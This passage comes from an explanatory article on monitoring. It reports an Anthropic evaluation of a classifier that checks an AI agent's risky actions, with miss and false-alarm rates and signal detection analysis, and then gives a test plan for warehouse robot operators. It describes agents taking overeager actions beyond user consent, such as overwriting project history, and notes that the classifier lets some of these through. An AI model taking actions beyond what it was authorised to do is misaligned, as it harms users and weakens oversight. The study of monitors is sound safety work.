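| Quick check alone | 8.5% (850 of 10,000) | 6.6% (about 3 of 52) |
| Both checks | 0.4% (40 of 10,000) | 17% (about 9 of 52) |

In signal detection terms, the slower check is more sensitive (d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6) but requires much stronger evidence before it stops an action (the criterion, c, rises from about −0.1 to 0.8). Users get far fewer needless interruptions, but more overeager actions go ahead. With only 52 examples, the true share let through could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic ran this test with an older model, so the current figures may differ.

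In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" some work may not have meant it to overwrite the project's history. The software has to infer what she meant, and asking her would settle the matter only if she read the question.

We don't know whether 17% is better or worse than a human approver's rate. The 52 actions included some that employees had refused and some that were discovered only later, so they can't show what share people would normally catch. Anthropic considers the classifier a clear improvement for users who had turned off approvals, but not a replacement for careful human review where mistakes could do serious damage. The classifier also isn't designed to find ordinary bugs, such as code that ignores a customer's refunds.

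### Testing an arrangement before use

A company can find out much of what it needs to know by giving people the same monitoring task with and without the duty to intervene. For the warehouse, the test could go like this:

1. List the faults that matter and how soon someone has to notice each one. Set the pass mark in advance, such as 95% of swaying loads within two minutes.
2. Prepare several hours of simulated running with planted faults. Use equally difficult sessions for every arrangement, and vary the order so that practice doesn't favour one of them.
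3. To measure the readiness cost, have operators watch with a button that only sends a report, then with one that stops the robot, and compare the periods when nobody is intervening.
4. Add faults that the operator has to correct by joystick. Plant other faults at different times during each intervention and in the ten minutes after it.
5. Repeat the joystick sessions with each alternative, such as a separate responder or an automatic stop.
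6. Make many robots need help at once, as a power cut would, and see how long the last one waits.

The results should show where an arrangement fails as well as whether it does:

| Measure | How to record it | What a poor result may call for |
|---|---|---|
| Hits and false alarms | The share of planted faults reported and of normal states wrongly reported, for each operator and for the team | Fewer robots or a better display if sensitivity is low, and a stop that is easier to undo if the criterion is too strict |
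| Delay in noticing | The time from the start of a fault to the first report | A dedicated watcher or a better alert |
| Delay in acting | The time from the report to the first corrective action | More responders or an automatic stop |
| Recovery | The time after an intervention until operators detect faults as well as they did before it | A display of what changed while they were busy |
| Checking | How often each person inspects the robots | Individual feedback |
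| Mode errors | Attempts to control a robot that someone else has, and failures to control one's own | Handovers that the operator confirms |

Counting checks is especially useful because people make many of them even when nothing fails. Missed faults are harder to measure. A team that catches all 60 planted faults in a test could still be missing up to about 5% of such faults, at 95% confidence. A team that misses a few would need a longer test to show that it meets the same limit.

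The planted faults will also have to be far more frequent than real ones, or the test would take months. Frequent faults give operators more reason to keep checking, so they will probably catch a larger share than they would in ordinary work. To correct for this, the warehouse could keep planting an occasional harmless fault, with the operators' agreement, after the arrangement is in use and compare the share they catch then with the share they caught in the test.
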